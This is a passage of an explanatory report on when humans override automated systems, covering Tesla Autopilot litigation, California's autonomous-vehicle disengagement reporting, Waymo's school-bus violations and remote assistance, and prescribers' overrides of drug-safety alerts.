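This was an *unintended override*, an action that stops or replaces what an automated system is doing without the person intending that effect. McGee may well have meant to go faster, but if his testimony is right, he did not mean to give up automatic braking. The car's computer would record an override either way. The test for a justified override does not apply, however, because he had not decided that the system was wrong. It is more useful to ask whether the design made the mistake likely.

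Regulation No 157 includes a steering threshold specifically to prevent unintentional overrides. A similar threshold is harder to apply to the accelerator pedal, because a driver sometimes needs to accelerate out of danger immediately. The car could instead sound a clear warning that it will no longer brake for obstacles, or keep emergency braking active unless the driver presses the pedal much harder.

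#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and assigned most of the blame to McGee. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to the roughly $243 million reported in headlines.

Tesla argued that the car had no defect and that the driver's error alone caused the crash. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the US Chamber of Commerce filed briefs supporting the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's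 $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also filed in support of Tesla, asking the court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive award.

The appeal was still pending in September 2026, when Benavides's estate and Angulo urged the court to keep the verdict. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports their argument that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash. McGee's use of the pedal explains why the car did not brake, but the jury also had to consider why he thought it would.

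#### The limits of pedal data

A more recent crash shows how little a car's record of an override can reveal about the driver. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. Preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) indicate that he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

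The driver told police he had passed out, but his phone contained searches about the software not being aggressive enough, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The data are strong evidence that the software did not choose the car's speed, but they don't show whether he pressed the accelerator deliberately or while confused or unconscious. A carmaker would need different remedies for each case.

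### What California's disengagement reports counted

The largest public record of people overriding automated cars came from California. From 2014 until 2026, companies testing cars at Level 3 or above on the state's public roads had to report their "disengagements" each year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as the end of automated driving because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each one, companies had to state the type of road, describe the cause in plain language, and identify whether the car, the test driver, a passenger or a remote operator had ended automated driving. They also reported each car's monthly mileage.

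As a record of overrides, this had two weaknesses. It mixed cases where a person overrode the car with cases where the automation disengaged on its own. It also did not require companies to report what the car would have done next, which is the main thing a reviewer needs to know to judge whether a takeover was right.

Journalists and investors often ranked companies by miles per disengagement. Suppose two companies test identical software for 100,000 miles each, and in each test the software makes five mistakes that would cause a crash if the driver didn't intervene. One company tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they take over 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait, and they take over ten times. The second company looks five times better by this measure, but its drivers are more likely to take over too late. Publishing such a ranking can therefore reward companies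 for discouraging sensible overrides.

Companies were also harder to compare because they drove in different places, and drivers need to take over less often on a quiet motorway than in central San Francisco. Companies did not have to report disengagements in cars operating under deployment permits, which allow use beyond testing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

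The definition of a disengagement was unclear in practice. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rule change describes the old reports as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the regulation itself was narrower. If companies differed in the same way about what to include, they were counting different things.

#### The new reports

California replaced its disengagement reports on 28 April 2026. Under California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies must report takeovers that respond to a system failure, monthly for test cars and quarterly for Level 3 cars in public use. Other reports cover mileage, collisions, driverless cars that become stuck, and hard braking during tests. Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second and decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a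 second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Since July, police have been able to issue notices when an automated car appears to break a traffic law.

These measures are harder to manipulate, and the braking threshold is the same for everyone. But the DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. If a car with no malfunction misjudges a cyclist and the test driver steers away, it is unclear whether that counts. The takeover might not appear in any report, though engineers and regulators could learn the most from overrides like this. The DMV dropped the old reports because they gave little insight into safety. That criticism is fair, but the DMV could have asked for better evidence about each takeover instead.

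### Replaying a takeover

Google's first disengagement report, covering September 2014 to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements. Of these, 272 followed a failure that the car had detected. In the other 69, the test driver had taken over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them if the driver had not taken over.

To replay a takeover in simulation, engineers start from the car's recorded position, speed and surroundings just before the driver acted, then let the software continue without the driver's input. They can't just replay the recorded movements of other road users, some of whom were reacting to the test driver, so they have to model how those road users would have behaved. If the simulated car hits something or comes too close, the engineers look for the error and change the software. Before putting the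 new version on the road, they run it on the same scene, on variations of it and on many unrelated scenes to check that the change has not caused new mistakes.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, later published results from this method. In a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of driving in Arizona with test drivers, plus a smaller number without, it counted 47 contacts with other road users or objects. Eighteen happened on the road. The other 29, which a count of real collisions would have missed, happened only in simulations of what would have followed if the test driver had not taken over.

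A replay's accuracy depends on how well it models other people's behavior. If simulated drivers brake more promptly than real ones, some takeovers will wrongly appear unnecessary. The company that built the car usually also runs the simulation, so outsiders have to trust its choices.

A replay is more useful for correcting the software than for judging the driver, because even an accurate replay does not determine whether the driver was right to take over. In 56 of Google's 69 cases the car would not have hit anything, but the drivers could not have known that. If 13 in 69 such takeovers prevent a collision, a policy of taking over is worthwhile as long as a collision is more than 4.3 times (56 divided by 13) as harmful as an unnecessary takeover. That is almost always true, so test drivers should make many takeovers that later turn out to be unnecessary.

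### Rules on monitoring and takeover requests

UN Regulation No 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor where the driver is looking. Nkusi and colleagues explain that older systems approved under Regulation No 79, many of which are still on the road, typically checked for hands on the wheel instead. The newer rules allow hands-off driving as long as the driver watches the road.

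A Regulation No 171 system must warn a driver who looks away for more than five seconds and escalate the warnings if the driver does not respond. In the Munich simulator, looking back for only 0.2 seconds cancelled such a warning, as the regulation allows. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, has a stricter test for repeated glances. It expects a warning when a driver looks away for a total of ten seconds within 30 seconds, and the driver must then look at the road for two seconds to clear it. This is an improvement, but neither rule would trigger a warning for drivers who, like those in Leeds, look at a hazard but do not act.

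At Level 3, the driver is allowed to look away from the road, so the car has to check whether the driver is available to take over. Regulation No 157 requires it to look for signs such as open eyes, deliberate movements or use of the controls, and to issue a takeover request if the driver remains unavailable. If the driver does not respond to a request, the car starts a manoeuvre to stop, normally at least ten seconds after the request began, but it may start sooner if there is a severe failure.

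A time budget of ten seconds seems adequate for most drivers. In the Delft experiment, the time budget that drivers preferred was about 6.1 seconds plus 0.86 times their takeover time, so ten seconds would suit anyone with a takeover time of up to about 4.5 seconds. The slowest drivers would need longer, and an automatic stop in a motorway lane is a poor outcome for them. The formula comes from one simple lane change in a simulator. A fixed minimum time budget with automatic stopping is still much safer than relying on the driver alone.

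### Whether an idle person can supervise

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." Designers automate a task because people are unreliable at it, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The better the machine works, the less practice they get and the less reason they have to pay attention.

Google reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had given up several years earlier on a system needing driver supervision, after it filmed employees napping and using their phones at motorway speeds. Nkusi and colleagues cite more recent four-week field trials in which drivers using Level 2 systems became more likely over time to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel, although those cars dated from 2017 and had older driver-monitoring systems.

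Supporters of supervised automation can reply that monitoring has improved and that people catch most failures. In Munich, 42 of the 45 drivers avoided the barrier. Drivers who had regularly encountered the system's limits did better, so a car that requires drivers to intervene more often might keep them ready. Researchers also disagree about whether drivers need to keep their hands on the wheel. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers responded faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel, while Nkusi and colleagues cite research suggesting that hands-free driving can be equally safe if the car monitors the driver's gaze.

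The disagreement is partly about what it means for supervision to "work". If three drivers in 45 miss a failure, supervision prevents 93% of the collisions the failure would otherwise cause, but 1,000 such failures across a large fleet would still cause about 67. An update that halves the number of failures will reduce collisions only if drivers miss less than twice the share they missed before. Nobody has good data on how the share of failures that drivers miss changes over months or years of use, but Bainbridge's argument gives reason to expect it to rise.

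Relying on drivers to supervise automation is easiest to justify when failures are frequent enough to keep them alert and slow enough to give them time to act, and hardest to justify when supervision is the only protection against a rare, sudden failure, as in the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. Carmakers should therefore keep automatic emergency braking active as a backup wherever they can. They should also test how well drivers supervise a system over repeated drives, because people who are attentive on their first day with it may not be on their fifth.

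## Remote staff answering for driverless cars: the Austin school bus case

When a driverless car's software cannot interpret a scene, the car can request help from a remote worker, who may be a thousand miles away and sees the street only through the car's sensors. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, one of these workers gave a wrong answer, and a Waymo car drove past a school bus that was picking up children.

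### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a driverless car information or advice, while the car's software keeps control of the steering and brakes. The car typically slows or stops when it meets something ambiguous, then sends camera images with a question or a proposed plan. The remote worker answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path. The software checks the advice against current sensor data before acting on it.

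Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described how the company's remote agents work in a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies. (Markey's office published the replies in one file, which opens with Aurora's, Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.) Each request from the software goes to a pool of agents, and one certified for that type of request answers it, usually within seconds. The software resolves most requests itself before an agent replies. Because agents do not watch particular cars and only respond to requests, they cannot catch a mistake that the software makes without sending one.

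Remote driving is different because a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time. Delay matters much more, since a car at 35 mph travels about four metres in a quarter of a second. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets a specialist move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when McNamara wrote.

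Remote staff get some requests about where to drive and others about facts. Koopman notes in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* that Waymo's staff appear to help determine the colour of traffic lights. The car's software can check a suggested path fairly well, because its sensors will detect a cyclist in the way. It has more trouble checking a factual answer if it sent the question because its own reading was uncertain.

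### What happened on 12 January

The sequence of events comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, the bus was stopped on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop.

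An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it. While stopped, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the vehicle behind it did the same. No crash occurred.

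The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report does not explain why the agent answered "No", what images the agent saw or for how long. It also does not establish whether the car would have moved off if nobody had replied. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing vehicles prompted the car's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

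Senator Edward J. Markey's staff ask in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines. The usual delay to Waymo's American centres is about 0.15 seconds, and the bus was signalling both when the car stopped and when it drove on, so a slightly old image would also have shown the signals. A poor image, a misunderstood question or the sight of other traffic moving past the bus could each explain the mistake better, but no public evidence supports any of them.

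### Whether the answer was an override

The agent's answer had the effect of an override, because the car was already waiting and the answer ended the wait. The agent may not have thought of it as one. The software had sent a question, and its designers expected either answer, so the agent did not contradict any output.

This error was the opposite of automation bias, because the software had taken the cautious action and a person then allowed the car to move. It resembles under-reliance on automation, except that the agent may not have known the software's estimate of how likely the bus was to be loading. Waymo's designers arguably relied too much on the agent, since one word from one person was enough to set the car moving.

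The test for a justified override still applies. Here p is the probability that the caution is unnecessary, F is the harm of waiting needlessly, and O is the harm of passing a bus that is loading. Most illegal passes hurt nobody, so O is an average over many harmless cases and a few terrible ones. F is tiny, especially for an empty car. If O is 50 times F, the agent should release the car only when at least 98% sure that the signals are off. A yes-or-no prompt does not convey this standard, so an agent who thinks the signals are *probably* off will naturally answer "No".

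### Making a wrong answer less dangerous

One remedy is to ask agents what they can see. The Austin prompt combined two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. A better prompt would have separate questions about the type of vehicle, the lights and the stop arms, and would allow "can't tell" as an answer. The car would stay stopped unless the agent reported seeing the lights off and the arms folded. This is a proposal, and none of the companies described such a prompt in their letters to Markey. Judging by Skitka's experiments, it would probably work better than reminding agents to be careful.

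A second remedy is for the car to keep to the cautious action unless two sources agree that it is unnecessary. Companies already use a version of this, in which the car's software checks advice before acting on it. Motional's cars will not follow a suggested path if they detect an object in it, and May Mobility's can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the industry's assurances that cars ignore dangerous advice. That is fair for traffic law, but the case is weaker evidence about collisions, since the car might still have braked for a child in its path.

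Requiring a second source for facts about school buses remains a proposal. The source could be another agent, much like the second doctor in Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement. If each agent wrongly cleared the car to pass one loading bus in 100, and their errors were independent, both would make the mistake for only one bus in 10,000. But two people looking at the same poor image will often make the same mistake, so a signal from the bus itself would be more useful. A product notice alongside School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* (2026) describes a system that already sends such warnings to approaching drivers, using a transponder or a fleet-tracking connection. Software should make the car wait when it receives a warning, but it should not assume the car can go whenever there is none, because many buses may lack the equipment.

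The strictest remedy is a hard stop, a restriction that no single agent can override. Companies already apply hard stops to remote driving, such as Tesla's speed limit, but a hard stop for school buses is only a proposal. The main objection is that cars would get stuck. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. A bus with a broken stop arm could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. A senior agent could therefore be allowed to release the car after confirming a specific fact, such as that the bus driver is waving traffic past. Waymo already reserves its most complex tasks for a senior team in the United States. Few cars would need this exception, since children usually board within a minute or two.

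### The recall and the incidents after it

The Austin school district had been reporting violations for months before remote staff in Michigan gave the wrong answer. On 17 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation into an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off.

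In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software change. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. A car waiting for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The fix prioritised staying stopped for a signalling bus over getting out of its way. Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

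This explanation probably did not cover every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six incidents there since May, which was before the faulty release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the Austin district alone had documented 19 violations by late November. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

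The district also doubted that the fix had worked. According to School Bus Fleet, the district complained of five violations after Waymo sent a letter on 5 November offering reassurance about its updates. Some of those cars may still have had the old software, since the rollout took until 17 November. But CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, and that the district said this violation happened after the fix.

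#### The request to stay off the roads

The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travelled to and from school, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m. (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) shows that NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused.

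A pause of more than eight hours a day would have been costly, but there were narrower options. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars, or using bus locations from tracking apps to route cars away from buses. He knew of no sign that Waymo had adopted either measure, though one of them would have been a sensible precaution while the fix was unproven. He also proposes clear criteria for when a company must suspend service, with a role for people outside the company.

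#### A second route to the same violation

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA's investigators asked Waymo what criteria its software and remote assistance used to let a car proceed past a stopped bus, and how the company made changes to the remote interface. Less than six weeks later, remote staff gave the wrong answer in Austin. The recall had dealt with cars that moved off because of their own calculations, so it could not by itself stop a car from acting on bad advice.

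CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo had at least two dozen violations in Austin by late January, at least four of them after the update. The NTSB's investigation includes another incident, on 14 January, that involved a bus on a special-needs route. The agency later added one from 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

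In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, and that NHTSA will try to determine their causes. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on someone recording the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's buses have enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta relied on people noticing the cars.

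### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has answered much of the criticism by citing its overall safety record. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports the company's figures, which show its cars having 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. It also says that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. This is a strong reason not to ban the cars, but it doesn't show that they behave well around school buses, because very little of their driving involves them.

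Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that the company's cars performed better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimates that they performed perhaps ten times worse.

The public figures are not enough to determine whether Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses at a higher rate than human drivers. Peña put violations by human drivers in Austin at more than 10,000 a year before the district reduced them. Waymo's cars committed two dozen in about half a school year, or roughly 48 a year. To match the human rate, they would need to have made up about 0.5% of the traffic that met stopped buses, and neither man gave that share. On 12 January, until the agent replied, the software did better than the five human drivers who passed the bus.

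### Who the remote staff are

Markey's inquiry produced the most detailed public account of remote assistance so far. The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave his office. The delays are one-way and exclude the time a person takes to answer.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Remote driving | Network delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
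| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from car to staff, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | At worst 333 |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence and training in American road rules. Markey's office objects to using agents there, partly because of the longer delay. Its report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. When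 a car is stationary, an extra tenth of a second matters much less than whether the agent answers correctly.

Waymo's letter describes training with recorded events, a test for each type of request, and recertification every six months. Managers measure correctness and handling time, which could encourage agents to answer quickly when they should look again. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. May Mobility turns mishandled sessions into training simulations, which seems more likely to help other staff avoid the same error. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work shifts of less than eight hours, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

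Waymo logs every interaction and audits the logs regularly, so it should have a good record of how often advice is wrong, but outsiders have no such record. All seven companies declined to disclose how often staff intervene. Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo withheld the information as confidential on 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident. The public learned about that incident in detail only when the NTSB published its report on 3 March.

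### Rules for remote staff

The United States has no general federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey reported wide variation in the companies' safety practices (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He is working on a bill that would regulate where remote staff work, their qualifications, acceptable delays and reporting.

California has gone further. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, part of the rules that replaced the state's disengagement reports in April 2026, defines remote assistants and remote drivers separately. A company seeking a permit for driverless cars must describe what triggers a request for assistance, what data staff receive, how they are trained, and the average and maximum delays. It must also explain how it tested whether operations remain safe despite those delays. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports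 that the rules also set licensing and training requirements for remote staff.

Since July, companies applying for driverless testing permits for lighter vehicles have had to certify that remote staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and can immobilise a car. This gives police and firefighters a quick way to stop a car, which Waymo's system of waiting for requests does not provide. According to Inside Global Tech, companies must also respond within 72 hours when police issue a notice of a traffic violation.

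California's requirement that companies describe the data their staff receive could help regulators spot an inadequate camera view. But it does not make companies justify the wording of their prompts or identify which precautions a single agent can override, so a company could comply and still let one agent's mistaken "No" send a car past a school bus.

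## Drug safety alerts that prescribers usually override

Doctors can dismiss most drug safety alerts quickly, and they usually do. Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), compared 34 studies of drug interaction alerts and found override rates from 55% to 98%. Several teams have reviewed patients' records to find out how many such overrides were justified.

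### How the software checks an order

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software compares it with the patient's record, including current drugs, allergies, age and recent test results. Most of the rules for this check come from a few companies that sell drug databases, and hospitals can adjust them.

The software checks for interactions by pairing the new drug with each drug the patient already takes and looking for a rule about that pair. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in Boston-area primary care that had about 5,000 such rules at three levels. A hard stop for life-threatening interactions made the doctor discontinue one of the drugs before going on. A soft stop for interactions likely to cause serious injury asked for a reason. Milder interactions produced a notice that did not interrupt the doctor.

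Allergy checks cover related drugs as well as the one on the patient's allergy list. If a patient has a recorded allergy to morphine, for example, an order for codeine may trigger an alert. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) found that only 9.7% of the allergy alerts at a large Alabama hospital in 2023 were for the exact drug on the patient's list. Duplicate checks look for an active order for the same or a similar drug. Dose checks compare the order with a normal range, and some systems lower that range for older patients or those with poor kidney function.

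People who write alert rules have good reason to warn too often. If an alert is missing and a patient dies, an investigation may find the gap, whereas an unnecessary alert takes a few seconds of a doctor's time that nobody counts. The software also lacks context. When a doctor replaces one blood thinner with another, the first may still be listed as active, so the software warns about a combination the patient will never take. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) describes a teaching hospital where one pair of blood thinners produced half of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts. Some false alarms there occurred because the software searched for interactions over too long a period.

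Hospitals can reduce false alarms by tailoring the alert rules, but they can lose that work when they switch systems. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had refined its own system for years before it moved to a commercial one in 2015, and the number of alerts then rose about fivefold. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found that doctors also overrode a larger share of the allergy and interaction alerts in the new system.

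### Why a false alarm can still deserve attention

Most alerts for rare harms are false alarms, and making the alerts more selective means missing some patients who will be harmed. Suppose a pair of drugs seriously harms one in 200 patients who take both. An alert on every order for the pair catches every case, but 995 of every 1,000 alerts are for patients who would have been fine.

Now suppose that the software also checks a blood test and warns only if the result is abnormal, as it is for 80% of the patients who would be harmed and 10% of the others. It then shows about 104 alerts instead of 1,000. Four of them are for patients who would be harmed, but the software misses the fifth. Whoever sets the rule has to decide whether nearly 900 fewer interruptions justify missing that patient.

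The doctor may still be right to follow the first alert. In the test for a justified override, p is 99.5%, F is the harm of changing a prescription that would have been safe, and O is the harm of going ahead with a dangerous one. The doctor should follow the alert if O is more than 199 times F. Switching makes sense every time if another antibiotic would work just as well, because F is then tiny, but F may be large enough to justify an override if the patient needs this particular drug.

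### How often overrides are right

Most of the detailed evidence comes from the Boston area. Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2018) studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital, and Slight's team studied 36 primary care practices. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and colleagues, 2020) covers the most important interaction alerts in a newly installed system. Another team followed overrides in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's. The Alabama figures are the most recent from a large hospital, but nobody there reviewed whether each override was right.

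| Study | Alerts | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Harm found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight and colleagues, 2009–2011 | Interactions, primary care | 60% | 68% of 496 | Not measured |
| Nanji and colleagues, published 2018 | Allergies, interactions and duplicates, hospital | 73% | About 60% | Not measured |
| Edrees and colleagues, 2016–2017 | High-priority interactions, hospital and outpatient | 96% | 45% of 564 | 29 adverse events in 423 overrides where the patient got the drug |
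| Boston intensive care units, 2016–2017 | Five types | 88% | 82% of 2,448 | 56 adverse events in 1,636 overrides where the patient got the drug |
| Masud and colleagues, 2023 | Allergies, hospital | 99% | Not reviewed | Not measured |

The averages combine types of alert with very different results. At the 793-bed hospital, reviewers approved 98% of overrides of duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% of allergy alerts and 82.5% of alerts proposing a substitute from the hospital's list of preferred drugs. They approved only 26.4% of overrides when the alert suggested a different drug because of the patient's age, and 2.2% when it did so because of the patient's kidney function.

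Despite that last figure, doctors sometimes have good reason to override kidney alerts. In the intensive care units, half of the overridden kidney alerts that reviewers examined were for electrolytes such as potassium, and many were for patients whose kidneys were already recovering. Reviewers judged most of these overrides appropriate because the alerts were trivial. The hospital's old system had no electrolyte alerts of this kind.

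#### What "appropriate" meant

Methods for judging overrides varied across the studies. In the intensive care units, two pharmacists applied written criteria for each type of alert and agreed on 92% of cases. One criterion was whether the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Another allowed doctors to use a risky drug for a dying patient's comfort if the dose was reasonable.

In the study by Slight and colleagues, a physician and a pharmacist first marked an override as inappropriate if the drug combination was on a list of serious risks, which included sharp falls in blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to some antidepressants and painkillers. They checked the patient's chart only for the remaining overrides, so they would have marked an override for a listed pair as inappropriate even if the doctor had a good reason for it. The sample also came from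 the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often, so the 68% may not apply to their colleagues.

Edrees and colleagues found that 45% of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate, a figure that needs similar care. They reviewed all 193 overrides of the most severe alerts but only 371 of the 15,125 others. Reviewers judged one override appropriate in the first group and about 69% in the second. Because the first group was a small share of all overrides, roughly two-thirds of the total were appropriate if the sample was typical.

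The result for severe alerts is still the most worrying in these studies. The reviewed alerts concerned drug pairs previously designated as hard stops. When doctors could override these alerts, they did so 87% of the time, nearly always without a reason the reviewers accepted.

#### Harm after an override

Adverse events were more common after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones, which suggests that the reviewers' criteria reflected real differences in risk. In the high-priority interaction study, 9.4% of inappropriate overrides led to an adverse event, compared with 4.3% of appropriate ones. In intensive care, the rates were 16.5 per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones, and adjusting for age, sex and severity of illness barely changed the difference.

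Reviewers classed 52 of the 56 intensive care events as only possibly caused by the drug, and many were abnormal heart tracings, not symptoms. One of those 52 events was fatal. A doctor overrode an alert and prescribed trazodone, a sedating antidepressant, to a patient who already had an abnormal heart tracing and was taking ritonavir, an antiviral. The patient was also receiving quetiapine for agitation. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later.

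The event rates also imply that about three-quarters of the 56 events followed overrides that the reviewers had approved, because there were so many of those.

Other studies found little harm. Wong and colleagues found no adverse events after 43 overrides of alerts for drug pairs that doctors should never combine, but 43 cases are too few to rule out an adverse-event rate of several per cent. At the teaching hospital with the blood-thinner alerts, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. This low rate is reassuring, but pharmacists who see thousands of false alarms may also become less attentive.

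#### Newer figures

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined results from many hospitals and estimated that prescribers overrode 79.8% of interaction alerts. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients.

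Alerts can still be useful when doctors override 90% of them, because the other 10% may change some dangerous orders. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, and 58 of them found that alerts improved prescribing. About ten of the studies examined patients' outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the studies had weak designs, so these counts probably overstate the effect.

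Prescribers respond differently when an alert uses a specific fact about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to clear painkillers such as ibuprofen. Prescribers accepted 63% of these alerts between 2020 and 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had used such painkillers before, but only about 4% of those for other patients.

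### Which reasons held up

Doctors often had a good reason to override an alert, which was that the patient had already tolerated the drugs. Slight and colleagues accepted this reason in 63 of 78 cases because enough time had passed for the newer drug to build up fully in the body. In the other 15, the record did not support the doctor's claim that the patient had tolerated the drugs.

In 70% of the Alabama cases, the patient had already received the drug that triggered the allergy alert, so software might be able to use the same reason to suppress many alerts. Masud and colleagues estimate that between 52% and 70% of the alerts might be safe to suppress. The lower figure is more convincing because it counts only patients who received the drug after someone recorded the allergy. An earlier dose may have caused the reaction. Even a later dose doesn't prove that the patient tolerated the drug,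 so a hospital would need to check that no reaction followed.

Doctors also often justify an override by saying that the benefit outweighs the risk. This can be clearly right, as when a patient on a beta blocker carries an adrenaline injector for severe allergic reactions. The two drugs interact, but an untreated reaction could kill the patient, so Slight's reviewers accepted these overrides. The claim is harder to verify when the benefit is modest or another drug would work. Doctors gave the lack of a reasonable alternative as their only reason for just two of the 496 overrides in Slight's study.

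#### Whether doctors did the monitoring they promised

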